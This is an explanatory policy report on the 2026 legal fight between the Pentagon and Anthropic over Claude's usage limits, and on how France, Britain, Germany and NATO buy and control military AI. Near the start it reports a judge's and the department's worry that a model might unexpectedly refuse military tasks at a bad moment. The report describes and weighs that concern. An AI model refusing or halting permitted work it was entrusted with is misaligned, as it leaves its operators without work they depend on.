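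Lin and Katsas differ more over what such refusals prove. Lin gave the incident little weight because it involved the commercial version of Claude, and she treated the two disputed limits as purely contractual. Katsas considered the company's restrictions together, noting that Anthropic trains Claude on principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom, and has disabled it from helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. A department that doesn't know exactly what this training will lead the model to refuse might reasonably worry about a refusal at a bad moment. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him describing this as "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

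The worry about refusals is fair, but it applies to every frontier model, and Anthropic would not have removed it by signing an "any lawful use" clause. If refusals were the real danger, the department needed to test each supplier's model on military tasks and compare how often the models failed.

The majority's other factual point was that the department had become unsure whether Claude would perform after a dispute over its use in an overseas operation, the one in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor. Amodei had given an assurance before the designations that the company did not object. That should have settled the doubt about that operation, but perhaps not about future ones.

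### Where the cases stand

Lin's ruling removes the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the section 4713 designation remains in force. In practice, the position is close to what it was in April, when the courts first split. According to MeriTalk, defence contractors at that time could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep dealing with Anthropic.

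On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most such requests.

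The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, concerns only Lin's temporary order of March. As of August the appeal was on hold because both sides had asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit. The September ruling ended the original reason for waiting, but the D.C. Circuit case is still unfinished because of the rehearing request. A permanent injunction normally replaces a temporary one, so the government would have to challenge Lin's final judgment to undo her August ruling. If the two appeals courts disagree about the constitutional questions, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take the case.

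By early October the Pentagon had moved its work to other models, and neither court could have made it keep using Claude. The rulings could still affect Anthropic's access to military business through contractors, its reputation, and how much power future Secretaries have over suppliers.

### The case for excluding a supplier altogether

The department's justification is most persuasive when it concerns dependence. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that the armed forces need full access to a model "if its technology is integrated into our sensitive systems". AFPI, a policy group that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".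 But Anthropic's two limits were in its terms from the beginning, which weakens this argument. The department built Claude into its systems under those limits and later decided they were unacceptable.

The government also had a practical reason to want more than an ordinary contract termination, because other companies' products contained Claude too. Lin answered that existing rules already cover subcontractors, and quoted one that bars contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has debarred. But that rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, and a company might argue that Claude is one. The government's argument may therefore be stronger than Lin allowed, though Michael's memo did not make it. The department could also have written the exclusion into its contracts with Palantir and the other companies.

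The US government's actions after the designation make the security case look weaker. In April the White House held what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with Amodei about using Mythos, the company's model for finding software flaws. At about the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was beginning to deploy it. A company that might poison its models would be an odd choice to help protect critical software, although officials could have believed that Mythos was too useful to give up despite the risk.

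### What other companies fear

Trade associations told the San Francisco court that the results had been "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members did not know which rules applied if Claude had helped to write part of a product they sold to the Pentagon. They also feared that the government could do the same to them without prior findings. The associations represent companies that want favourable terms from the government, so their alarm about the precedent is partly self-interested. The confusion among contractors is better documented, because individual customers acted on it.

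More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government pointed to the company's spring growth, but Lin gave that little weight because her order had blocked most of the measures by then.

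Pressure on other customers can therefore work without legal force. The government admitted that Hegseth's order to contractors was unlawful, but he never withdrew it, and Lin noted that the department could enforce it by quietly choosing other companies. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling doesn't require them to stop, but for a contractor with a large military business and a small Claude subscription, dropping Claude is safe and costs little, and a court can't order the contractor to take the risk of keeping it.

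CCIA warns that the decision exposes a supplier's ordinary licensing terms to the same treatment. A company negotiating with the Pentagon now has to consider the consequences of failing to agree as well as the value of the deal. Before 2026, the worst likely result of a failed negotiation was no contract. A supplier can reduce this risk by staying out of military work from the start, which would leave the department with fewer companies to choose from.

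### Pressure outside the contract

Agencies can also drop a company under NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts. The rule doesn't require them to find that the company might sabotage anything, so the argument over the words "adversary" and "manipulate" doesn't arise. But a memorandum cannot authorise retaliation for speech, and a refusal in a single negotiation may not amount to the repeated "pattern of conduct" that the rule requires.

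Export controls reach further because they can affect every customer. They restrict which foreign countries and people may receive a technology. A company that offers a model to the public online can't easily separate its users that way, so a restriction on foreigners may take the model away from everyone. On 12 June, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

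The dates do not show that the Pentagon asked for this or that the contract dispute was the reason. The Commerce Department has its own concerns about powerful models reaching rival states. But the 19-day withdrawal showed all providers that the government can stop their commercial sales as well as their military ones. A company deciding whether to refuse a contract term will have that in mind, even if no official mentions it.

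## How other defence ministries set their terms

When the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, customers abroad lost them too. A French parliamentary inquiry was studying the country's digital dependence at the time, and its report described the episode as the cut-off its members had been worrying about, according to Theatrum Belli, a French defence website. America's allies want speed and freedom of use, as the Pentagon does, but they also want sovereignty, which means being able to keep using a model whatever a foreign company or government decides.

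To turn this wish into a requirement, a ministry has to settle four matters:

| Matter | What the ministry wants | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On its own servers, or in a cloud it controls | The servers need foreign chips and spare parts |
| Who holds the model's weights | A copy in its own hands | The copy gets older while rivals' models improve |
| Who can update the model | Its own staff decide what to install, and can adapt the model | Only the provider can train a successor |
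| Whose law governs the contract | Its own country's | Another country's export rules or sanctions may still apply |

A ministry that rents an American model in a domestic data centre has settled where the model runs, but the provider can still withdraw it. If the ministry holds the weights on its own disconnected servers, it can keep running the model even if the provider goes bankrupt.

Foreign law is the hardest of the four to escape. American arms export rules can apply to a part even after it has been built into someone else's weapon. Caroline Colombier, a French deputy, told the defence committee that a single such component puts French equipment under foreign legal constraint, and that French manufacturers apply to the US authorities for several hundred licences a year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Sanctions can also affect individuals. Theatrum Belli reports that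 a judge at the International Criminal Court, under American sanctions, lost online accounts and card payments overnight. Google confirmed to the inquiry that the judge could no longer use its services, even privately.

No country can control everything its forces use. François Cormier-Bouligeon and Aurélien Saintoul, who presented the committee's study of military dependence, wanted France to decide what it must control completely, where it will accept dependence, and on whom. These decisions are more useful than a general promise of independence because a ministry can make them separately for a chatbot and a targeting system.

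### France: the mandate of AMIAD

France's defence AI agency, AMIAD, began work on 1 May 2024. Its director reports to the defence minister through an executive committee that sets the ministry's AI strategy. The minister chairs the committee, whose members include the chief of the defence staff and the head of the arms procurement agency, the DGA. The CDAO had comparable access to the Pentagon's leadership until August 2025, when it moved down a level in the hierarchy.

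AMIAD also has an unusual combination of powers. Under the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024), the director can sign defence contracts and is the ministry's technical authority on defence AI. The agency can build AI services or commission them. It can certify products, including its own, and sets the method for evaluating outside products. A start-up might therefore have its software assessed by an agency that is developing something similar. France has few people who could do this work, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but a second assessor would make the results easier to trust.

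The ministry also has its own computing. In October 2024, the Ministère des Armées (2024) announced what it called Europe's largest classified computing capacity dedicated to AI. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French operator Orange jointly won the contract to build the machine. French staff can run it offline, so the ministry controls what happens on it, but not who makes the replacement parts.

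The administrative staff of the Ministère des Armées built GenIAl.intradef, a generative AI platform for office work, and AMIAD and others helped put it into service. The ministry tested it for several months before extending it across the forces. The platform does some of the same work as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, but the ministry built it itself instead of opening a portal to companies' products.

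### The agreement with Mistral

Mistral AI, founded in Paris in April 2023, is the main French developer of language models. AMIAD signed a first memorandum with it on 4 March 2025. The memorandum covers the development of products for the French forces and joint research on subjects such as robotics and models small enough to run on a vehicle or drone. The Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) gives technological sovereignty as the aim.

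A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025. It sets the terms on which the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service can place orders later, and AMIAD oversees it. The ministry has not disclosed the agreement's value, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. By October 2026 the uses included drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and work on Pendragon, a robotic unit, according to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026).

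Mistral said that its products would run "on France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune models (train them further for particular work), Marchandon reported for Reuters. The hosting terms are therefore clear, but the other terms are less so because the contract is not public. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has said that the company charges for a licence and services when it installs its software on a customer's own machines. If the ministry has such a licence, it may hold the model weights but lose the right to use them when the three years end. It could then use one of Mistral's openly released models, but that might be older or weaker.

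### Why Mistral's usage policy may not matter

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* lists "weapons development, military and warfare" among its prohibited high-risk uses, yet the French army is a customer. The policy probably does not apply to the army because of where the model runs. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, a commentary on the company's terms, the policy does not cover products that customers run on their own infrastructure. If so, the ministry would have obtained, by hosting the model itself, much of what the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic through an "any lawful use" clause. The framework agreement may contain its own limits, but neither side has announced any.

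Mensch says the company doesn't want a say in any case. In May 2026 he told the inquiry on digital dependence under oath that Mistral lacked the democratic legitimacy to tell the armed forces what they could do with its products (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026)). He said its duty was to explain how reliable a tool was, and the army would then decide. He repeated the point to journalists two weeks later: "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business" (AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026)).

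This is close to Hegseth's argument about unelected executives, but here the supplier is making it. It is also good for business, since defence brings in 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue. The weak point is the duty to advise, because a provider that considers its model too unreliable for a weapon can say so, but under Mensch's approach it would still supply the model if the army disagreed. Mensch told the deputies that the forces currently use AI within the limits of what it can do. He may be right, but the forces are his customer, and the public has no test results to compare with his account.

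In its published standard terms for products on customers' own infrastructure, Mistral AI reserves the right to create aggregated or anonymised statistics from usage and operational data. This is probably harmless for a bank, but a sudden rise in requests from one army headquarters could reveal that an operation is coming. A ministry therefore has good reason both to exclude the clause from its contract and to keep the servers disconnected.

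### Faster purchasing and open systems

On 19 June 2026, a week after the American order against Anthropic, Catherine Vautrin, France's defence minister, declared defence AI an "essential security interest". EU treaties let member states depart from the normal purchasing rules to protect such interests, so France can buy from chosen suppliers without the usual competition. Vautrin expected some purchases to take weeks instead of months. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the ministry must also control any dependencies it accepts, and AMIAD is to put the decision into practice.

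The declaration may cover less than Vautrin's speech suggested. She mentioned intelligence, cybersecurity and the preparation of forces, but the ministry defines defence AI as AI built into systems for using or suppressing force. An assistant that drafts contracts would be unlikely to qualify. European courts also interpret this exception narrowly and expect a government to show that it needs the exception, so a company that lost business could have grounds for a legal challenge. The Pentagon has more freedom, because its "other transaction" agreements can cover nearly any prototype.

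In November, La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported that the DGA was reviewing its contract clauses. The DGA wants to make contractors supply open systems that can accept AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, the ministry's own agency. Like Hegseth's order on modular systems, this is meant to stop the maker of a ship or command system from deciding whose AI goes into it. The French version favours the ministry a little more, since its own agency is one of the suppliers.

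The preference for French suppliers has also hurt France's efforts to win European funding. France sought such funding for Arcadia, a command and control system that involves Mistral and the defence companies Thales and Safran. The bid included around ten manufacturers from several countries but failed, and the project was "deemed too typically French", according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). For countries such as Poland or Spain, a command system that depends on France is still foreign, so France has to choose between keeping control of such systems and sharing their cost.

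### The United Kingdom

Britain has divided the work that France gave to AMIAD, so an AI company may discuss its model with one office and its contract with another. The Ministry of Defence set up its Defence AI Centre in 2022 to spread AI through the forces, and the centre is still the nearest British counterpart to the American and French offices. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 put more weight on buying quickly. It gave the National Armaments Director authority over much of the ministry's purchasing and backed a new body, UK Defence Innovation, with an annual budget of at least £400 million for new technology. It also called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

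The ministry has relied heavily on American companies. In September 2025 it chose Google Cloud for a £400 million secure cloud, to be hosted in Britain. That month it also announced a partnership with Palantir. The company planned to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country, and the ministry would look for defence work worth up to £750 million over five years. The British government also signed a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, which lists defence and security among the areas to explore.

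British officials call the Google arrangement sovereign, which is partly true. The data stay in Britain, and because the cloud runs without an outside connection, Google can't easily switch it off from California. But Google is an American company, and it writes the software and supplies the updates. If Washington ordered it to stop, the British system would probably keep running for a while but gradually become less secure. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely ministers think such an order is, and British defence policy has for decades been based on the assumption that it is very unlikely.

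Britain's Ministry of Defence, rather than the companies, sets the rules on responsible use. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets out five principles: human-centred design, responsibility, understanding, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a directive issued in November 2024, sets out how project teams should apply the principles and makes named senior officers responsible for their application.

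The phrase about human involvement gives officers about as much discretion as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". JSP 936 does make a named person responsible for defending a team's interpretation of it, which helps when something goes wrong. But the ministry can rewrite both documents, so neither gives the protection that a limit in a provider's contract would.

### Germany and NATO

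Germany also buys American software but takes stronger precautions with hosting. In 2025 BWI, the state-owned company that runs the armed forces' IT, signed a contract for two separate installations of Google's cloud in its own data centres, with no connection to Google or the public internet. Google would not be able to see the data or shut the system down remotely, but Germany, like Britain, would still need Google for new versions.

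NATO mostly relies on its members' equipment, but it has bought some AI software for its own headquarters. In March 2025 its communications agency bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for the command that runs alliance operations. NATO said it completed the purchase only six months after stating the requirement. NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI date from 2021 and start with lawfulness.

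The purchase worried some members of the alliance. Saintoul told the French defence committee that NATO is the main vehicle for American influence, spreading American doctrine and equipment, and called the choice of Palantir a worrying example. A French officer at a NATO headquarters may have to learn Palantir's software to work with allies, and a French command system would then have to exchange data with it. A member can therefore come to depend, through NATO, on a supplier it has avoided at home.

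| | Lead office | Main providers | Hosting | Limits on use | Stated rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Super Intelligence Office, formerly the CDAO | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and others | Approved commercial clouds and classified networks | Any lawful use, with some negotiated wording | "Adversaries", most often China |
| France | AMIAD | Mistral | The ministry's own infrastructure | The armed forces decide; contract not public | Russia |
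| United Kingdom | Defence AI Centre, with purchasing elsewhere | Palantir, Google Cloud | Secure cloud in Britain | Ministry's five principles | Russia, then China |
| Germany | Shared between the ministry and BWI | Google Cloud | Disconnected servers in BWI's data centres | Government opposes lethal weapons beyond human control | Russia |
| NATO | Communications and Information Agency | Palantir | Alliance networks | Six principles | Russia |

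The last column helps explain some of the others. China's language models are close to American ones in capability, so the Pentagon worries about having the newest version. Russia is a much weaker competitor in language models, but it uses AI heavily in drones, as Mensch told the deputies. A European ministry preparing for Russia has less reason to insist on a model released last month and more reason to make sure its software still works when communications fail or an ally changes its mind.

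### What a smaller buyer can do

A ministry's influence over a provider depends largely on how much of the provider's revenue it supplies. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI had a ceiling of $200 million, about 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue at the time, and most European ministries could offer far less. A large American company could refuse if such a ministry asked for a special version of its model or a copy of the weights.

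The French ministry could not build a rival model either. Army Recognition puts French defence AI funding at €130 million in 2024, with a plan to double it by the end of the current military spending law. Mensch said Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026. Even the doubled budget would cover only about a quarter of that, and it also has to fund the ministry's other AI work.

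A small buyer has more influence over a domestic supplier. If Mistral meets its 2026 revenue target of €1 billion and defence keeps its current share, defence would bring in €100 million to €150 million. The company would notice losing that money, and its managers are subject to French law. But buying domestically limits the ministry's choice. The Decoder calls Mistral the only EU company with competitive language models, so if its models fall behind or its prices rise, AMIAD has no comparable French company to turn to.

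Mistral is also partly dependent on the United States. American venture funds own less than 30% of it, according to Mensch, who said the company wants to stay independent and eventually list its shares. He also told the inquiry that Europe obviously could not compete in AI without depending on non-European companies. Buying from Mistral also leaves the American software around the model in place. The inquiry's report, published by the Assemblée nationale, describes a general dependence on Microsoft's operating systems and office programs.

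Open-weight models are the cheaper way to get control, because the developer cannot take back a copy that a ministry has downloaded. The licence may still restrict its use. The terms that Microsoft publishes for Meta's Llama models forbid uses "related to military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". Meta has made exceptions for the United States and some of its allies, so permission again depends on a foreign company. A ministry that ignored the licence would keep a working model but would risk a lawsuit and embarrassment. It would also need its own engineers to secure and maintain the model. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a European army might not want to rely on a model whose training nobody outside the developer has seen.

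The main drawback of either choice is likely to be a less capable model. Mensch disputes this for cybersecurity. He told the inquiry that Mistral's models could find all the software flaws attributed to Anthropic's Mythos, and that the French army could not let Mythos scan its code because the resulting dependence would be nearly impossible to reverse. His warning about dependence is reasonable, though he is a competitor. His performance claim is weaker, because finding a flaw that someone has already described is easier than discovering a new one. When Mensch testified, the EU was negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their strongest cybersecurity models, according to The Decoder. European officials evidently thought those models offered something they could not get from European providers.

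A ministry can choose different models for different uses. It could run a domestic or open-weight model for classified planning, where losing access would be most dangerous, and rent the strongest American model to check unclassified software for flaws. It would need staff who know both models, and would have to use the domestic or open-weight one regularly so that people could rely on it in a crisis.

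### Could Anthropic's dispute happen in Europe?

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon "could not take the same shape" in Europe. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European company that refused a military use would therefore have no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to, and could rely only on its contract.

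The description of the AI Act is right, but the lack of a regulator to appeal to doesn't distinguish Europe from the United States. Anthropic also had no AI regulator to appeal to, only a contract, when it refused. It won in San Francisco because American law limits what officials can do, including by protecting free speech. The Act's exemption is also narrower than it sounds, since a company that sells the same model to civilians still has to follow the Act's rules for that model.

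Other governments can also exclude or compel suppliers, and a company could contest any of these measures in court, though judges in most countries tend to defer to the government on security. Under the EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement, a ministry can exclude a bidder it considers too unreliable for the state's security, even on secret evidence. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 goes further and lets ministers put a supplier on a debarment list for national security reasons. In France, a 2023 law lets the government order defence suppliers to carry out its contracts before others, and renewed older powers to requisition goods and services in a serious crisis.

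Practical reasons support Constantin's conclusion better. Mistral has given up any claim to a veto, so the French ministry has nothing to punish. The ministry also runs the models itself, so a quarrel over future terms would not stop it from using the models it already has. And no European defence minister has publicly told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with an AI company, as Hegseth did.

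A dispute in Europe is more likely to involve three parties: a European ministry, an American provider and the US government. Suppose Washington orders a provider to stop serving an ally during a trade dispute. The provider may want to continue and the ministry may have a sound contract, but a company will usually obey its own government, and many contracts excuse a supplier that the law prevents from delivering. Suing for damages would not restore the model in time to be useful, so the ministry would need to have the weights on its own servers already.

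France is better prepared for that case than Britain, but more exposed to a change of policy at Mistral. Mensch chose his position, and a later chief executive, or staff who object to a particular war, could press for limits like Anthropic's. The Pentagon had several American companies ready to replace Claude, but a French minister with only one domestic supplier would find it much harder to let that supplier leave, and would have more reason to use the powers of compulsion that Hegseth only threatened to use.

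## How far the demands change what developers do

Mistral left decisions about military use to the French army without any public threat from a minister, while Anthropic kept two limits despite severe threats. A ministry's demands therefore only partly explain what a developer does. A change in a company's rules or products is good evidence of the ministry's influence only if the demand came first and the company had no other strong reason for it.

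A ministry's demands can influence a company through several channels. The easiest to measure is the money the ministry pays the company. The ministry can also offer access to classified problems and data. Defence work affects the company's reputation with other customers, and people who work for both the ministry and the company carry ideas between them. The company may also fear sanctions.

### What a $200 million agreement is worth to a provider

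Each of the CDAO's 2025 agreements had a ceiling of $200 million. Spread over two years, that is at most $100 million a year.

| Provider | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | About $400 billion in 2025 | 0.025% |
| Anthropic | About $81 billion, run rate at the end of October 2026 | 0.12% |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion in 2025 | 0.8% |
| xAI | About $0.4 billion, from one quarter of 2025 multiplied by four | 23% |

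A run rate projects a company's recent revenue over a full year. Anthropic's comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) and is well above what the company has earned so far this year because sales are growing fast. The xAI figure is the roughest. It rests on press reports about one quarter, from before SpaceX took over the company, and excludes the social network X.

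The agreement could have mattered a good deal to xAI but was tiny for Google. Still, the people who run Google's public-sector business would see $100 million a year as a large account, and they may argue internally for terms that the company as a whole doesn't need.

The share can also change quickly. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, or about $2.3 billion a year. When Anthropic signed in July 2025, $100 million a year was therefore about 4% of its revenue. Sixteen months later, the same sum was about one thirty-fifth as large a share. A ministry that offers a fixed sum loses influence as the provider grows.

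These percentages overstate the agreements' value in one respect, because the CDAO committed only about 1% of each ceiling at signing. But they leave out sales through Palantir or a cloud company, and any production contract that follows a successful prototype. Google has also shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle since December 2022. Even several times $100 million a year would be a small part of Google's or Anthropic's revenue.

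### Access, reputation and shared staff

The government has secret knowledge about weapons that companies can't get elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic and the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration developed a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and Anthropic then used it on ordinary Claude conversations. The example shows how government knowledge can change a civilian product better than it shows the Pentagon's influence, because the agency is outside the Defense Department and Anthropic was already worried about this danger.

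Access to military data probably changes commercial models less, because the Pentagon keeps the data on its own networks. A company could still learn what goes wrong by talking to military users.

Defence work can also reassure other customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that in June 2025 Claude received security approval for controlled unclassified work, and a bank or a civilian agency might take that approval as a recommendation. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1. They may have wanted later sales, political goodwill, or civil servants who were used to their product, but clearly not immediate revenue.

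The effect on reputation can also go the other way. Bowne asked AI firms whether they feared that defence contracts would harm their image and how comfortable they were with lethal uses, and still found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. Bowne finished the work in February 2023, when most frontier providers had little to sell to the armed forces and few had consumer products to protect. In February 2026, Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's American store just after President Trump told agencies to stop using it. Downloads of a free app bring in little money, but they suggest that some consumers liked Anthropic's refusal.

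In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, had joined OpenAI's board a year earlier. People with such ties can tell a company what the armed forces want, and can also persuade the armed forces to want what the company sells. OpenAI and Meta had already relaxed their rules on military work before these appointments, so the appointments can't explain those changes.

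### Why companies relaxed their rules on military work

OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their public rules before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo, so his "any lawful use" order did not cause the changes. Earlier interest from the Pentagon may have contributed.

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a rule against using its service to develop weapons or harm people. The company said it wanted clearer, more general rules, and that it was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima had been studying generative AI since August 2023. Defence interest therefore preceded the change and probably contributed to it, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon threatened OpenAI or made the revision a condition of anything. OpenAI had good reasons of its own, since a ban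 on all military use would have excluded a large customer even from harmless work such as checking software for flaws.

Meta's change in November 2024 had a more specific trigger, a news report that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Three days later, Meta opened the models to American national security agencies and their contractors. Its licence had forbidden military use, but Meta could not stop people in China who had already downloaded the weights. The ban had become hard to defend because it mainly restricted users who chose to comply. Meta gave Llama away, so direct revenue explains little of the change, and political embarrassment probably explains more.

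Google made the largest change in February 2025, when it dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, justified the new principles partly by global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Hegseth later made a similar argument in his memo, but that doesn't show that the Pentagon persuaded Google. The company had been selling cloud services to the department for two years, its rivals had already changed their policies, and the promise was making further sales awkward.

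The clearest case of a demand changing a provider's rules is Anthropic, which dropped most of its restrictions on the department after the demand of autumn 2025. The court gives no other reason for the concession. However, the concession changed only the terms for the department, not the rules for civilian customers.

### Products, teams and research

New government products often came before the CDAO's money. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, five months before its award. The department had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, four months before Anthropic's award. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude in some form since 2024, according to the court, so Anthropic was responding to existing customers. OpenAI for Government and xAI's Grok for Government launched much closer to the companies' awards, but both companies were trying to sell to the whole federal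 government, so the CDAO was one customer among many.

Research that a company would not have done without the armed forces is harder to find. The CDAO asked its four providers for agents, but every frontier company was already building them for programmers and offices. A better example is OpenAI's partnership with the defence company Anduril, announced in December 2024, to improve systems that detect and shoot down drones. Few civilian customers need such systems. However, the work came through a contractor and reflects military demand in general more than any priority the CDAO had set. Meta and Anduril began work on headsets for soldiers in May 2025, but Meta had spent years developing headsets for consumers, so much of the underlying research already existed.

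Classified projects may be larger than these public examples suggest. The best measure would be the share of a company's researchers and computing power devoted to work that has no civilian customer, but the companies don't publish it.

### What employees have been able to stop

Employees had their greatest success in 2018, when Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone video for Project Maven, which grew into the Maven Smart System. More than 4,000 employees, about 5% of the workforce, signed a letter against the work, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. A few days later it published the principles that included its promise on weapons.

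The protest changed Google's policy for almost seven years, but it did not stop Maven, because the Pentagon found other suppliers, with Palantir becoming the main one. The contract was also small, so Google could please its staff without losing much revenue, although some managers had hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

Employees have had less success since then. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, but two months later Google accepted use for "any lawful government purpose". Google also withdrew from the drone swarm contest that February, which suggests that objections to a particular weapon may still influence the company.

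OpenAI is a more doubtful case. On 2 March it strengthened the surveillance wording in its new Pentagon agreement, after criticism from employees and the public. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The criticism probably helped bring about the new wording, since OpenAI had little other reason to reopen an agreement it had just announced. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned over the agreement on 7 March, too late to have caused that change, and no public evidence shows that her resignation led to others.

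38 employees of major AI firms warned the San Francisco court that the measures against Anthropic could "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Frontier developers depend on a few thousand specialists whom competitors want to hire, so a small group of them has more influence than its size suggests. But specialists who object to military work now have fewer employers to choose from, because most of the leading American companies do it.

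### Did refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic business?

Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly since its refusal. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the second, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. Rijo puts the first half at $16.3 billion, so the first quarter brought in about $4.7 billion. Revenue in the second quarter, which began four weeks after Hegseth signed the designations, was therefore about two and a half times that of the first.

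This is strong evidence that the public quarrel did not scare off most customers. It is weaker evidence about what the full sanctions would have done, because the court blocked most of them on 26 March. Anthropic told the court that if the sanctions stood, it could lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department. The company might also have grown even faster without the dispute, which worried some customers and led one partner to switch models for its Food and Drug Administration work.

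When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and make customers delay or give up purchases, whatever the courts decide (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports similar warnings about lost revenue and disruption. These warnings may overstate the danger, because companies have a legal incentive to mention anything that might go wrong. Anthropic's list of risks ran to about 94 pages and included human extinction. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) also notes that companies routinely warn about changes in policy, especially if they sell to governments.

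The spending commitments in Anthropic's accounts are a better reason for concern. The company has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. That averages about $108 billion a year from November 2026, more than the company's current run rate. Anthropic therefore needs its sales to keep growing, and even a fairly short interruption could frighten lenders and investors.

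Anthropic's ownership made it easier to refuse the demands. According to Rijo, seven founders will keep 50.1% of the votes after the company lists its shares, so outside shareholders can't replace the management for losing a government customer. A company whose founders lack voting control might find it harder to refuse, particularly if its share price fell sharply on the day of a threat.

### The request to pause cryptography research

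On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their research on cryptography and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA is the part of the Defense Department that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Its request didn't depend on a contract. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the request was several weeks old by then.

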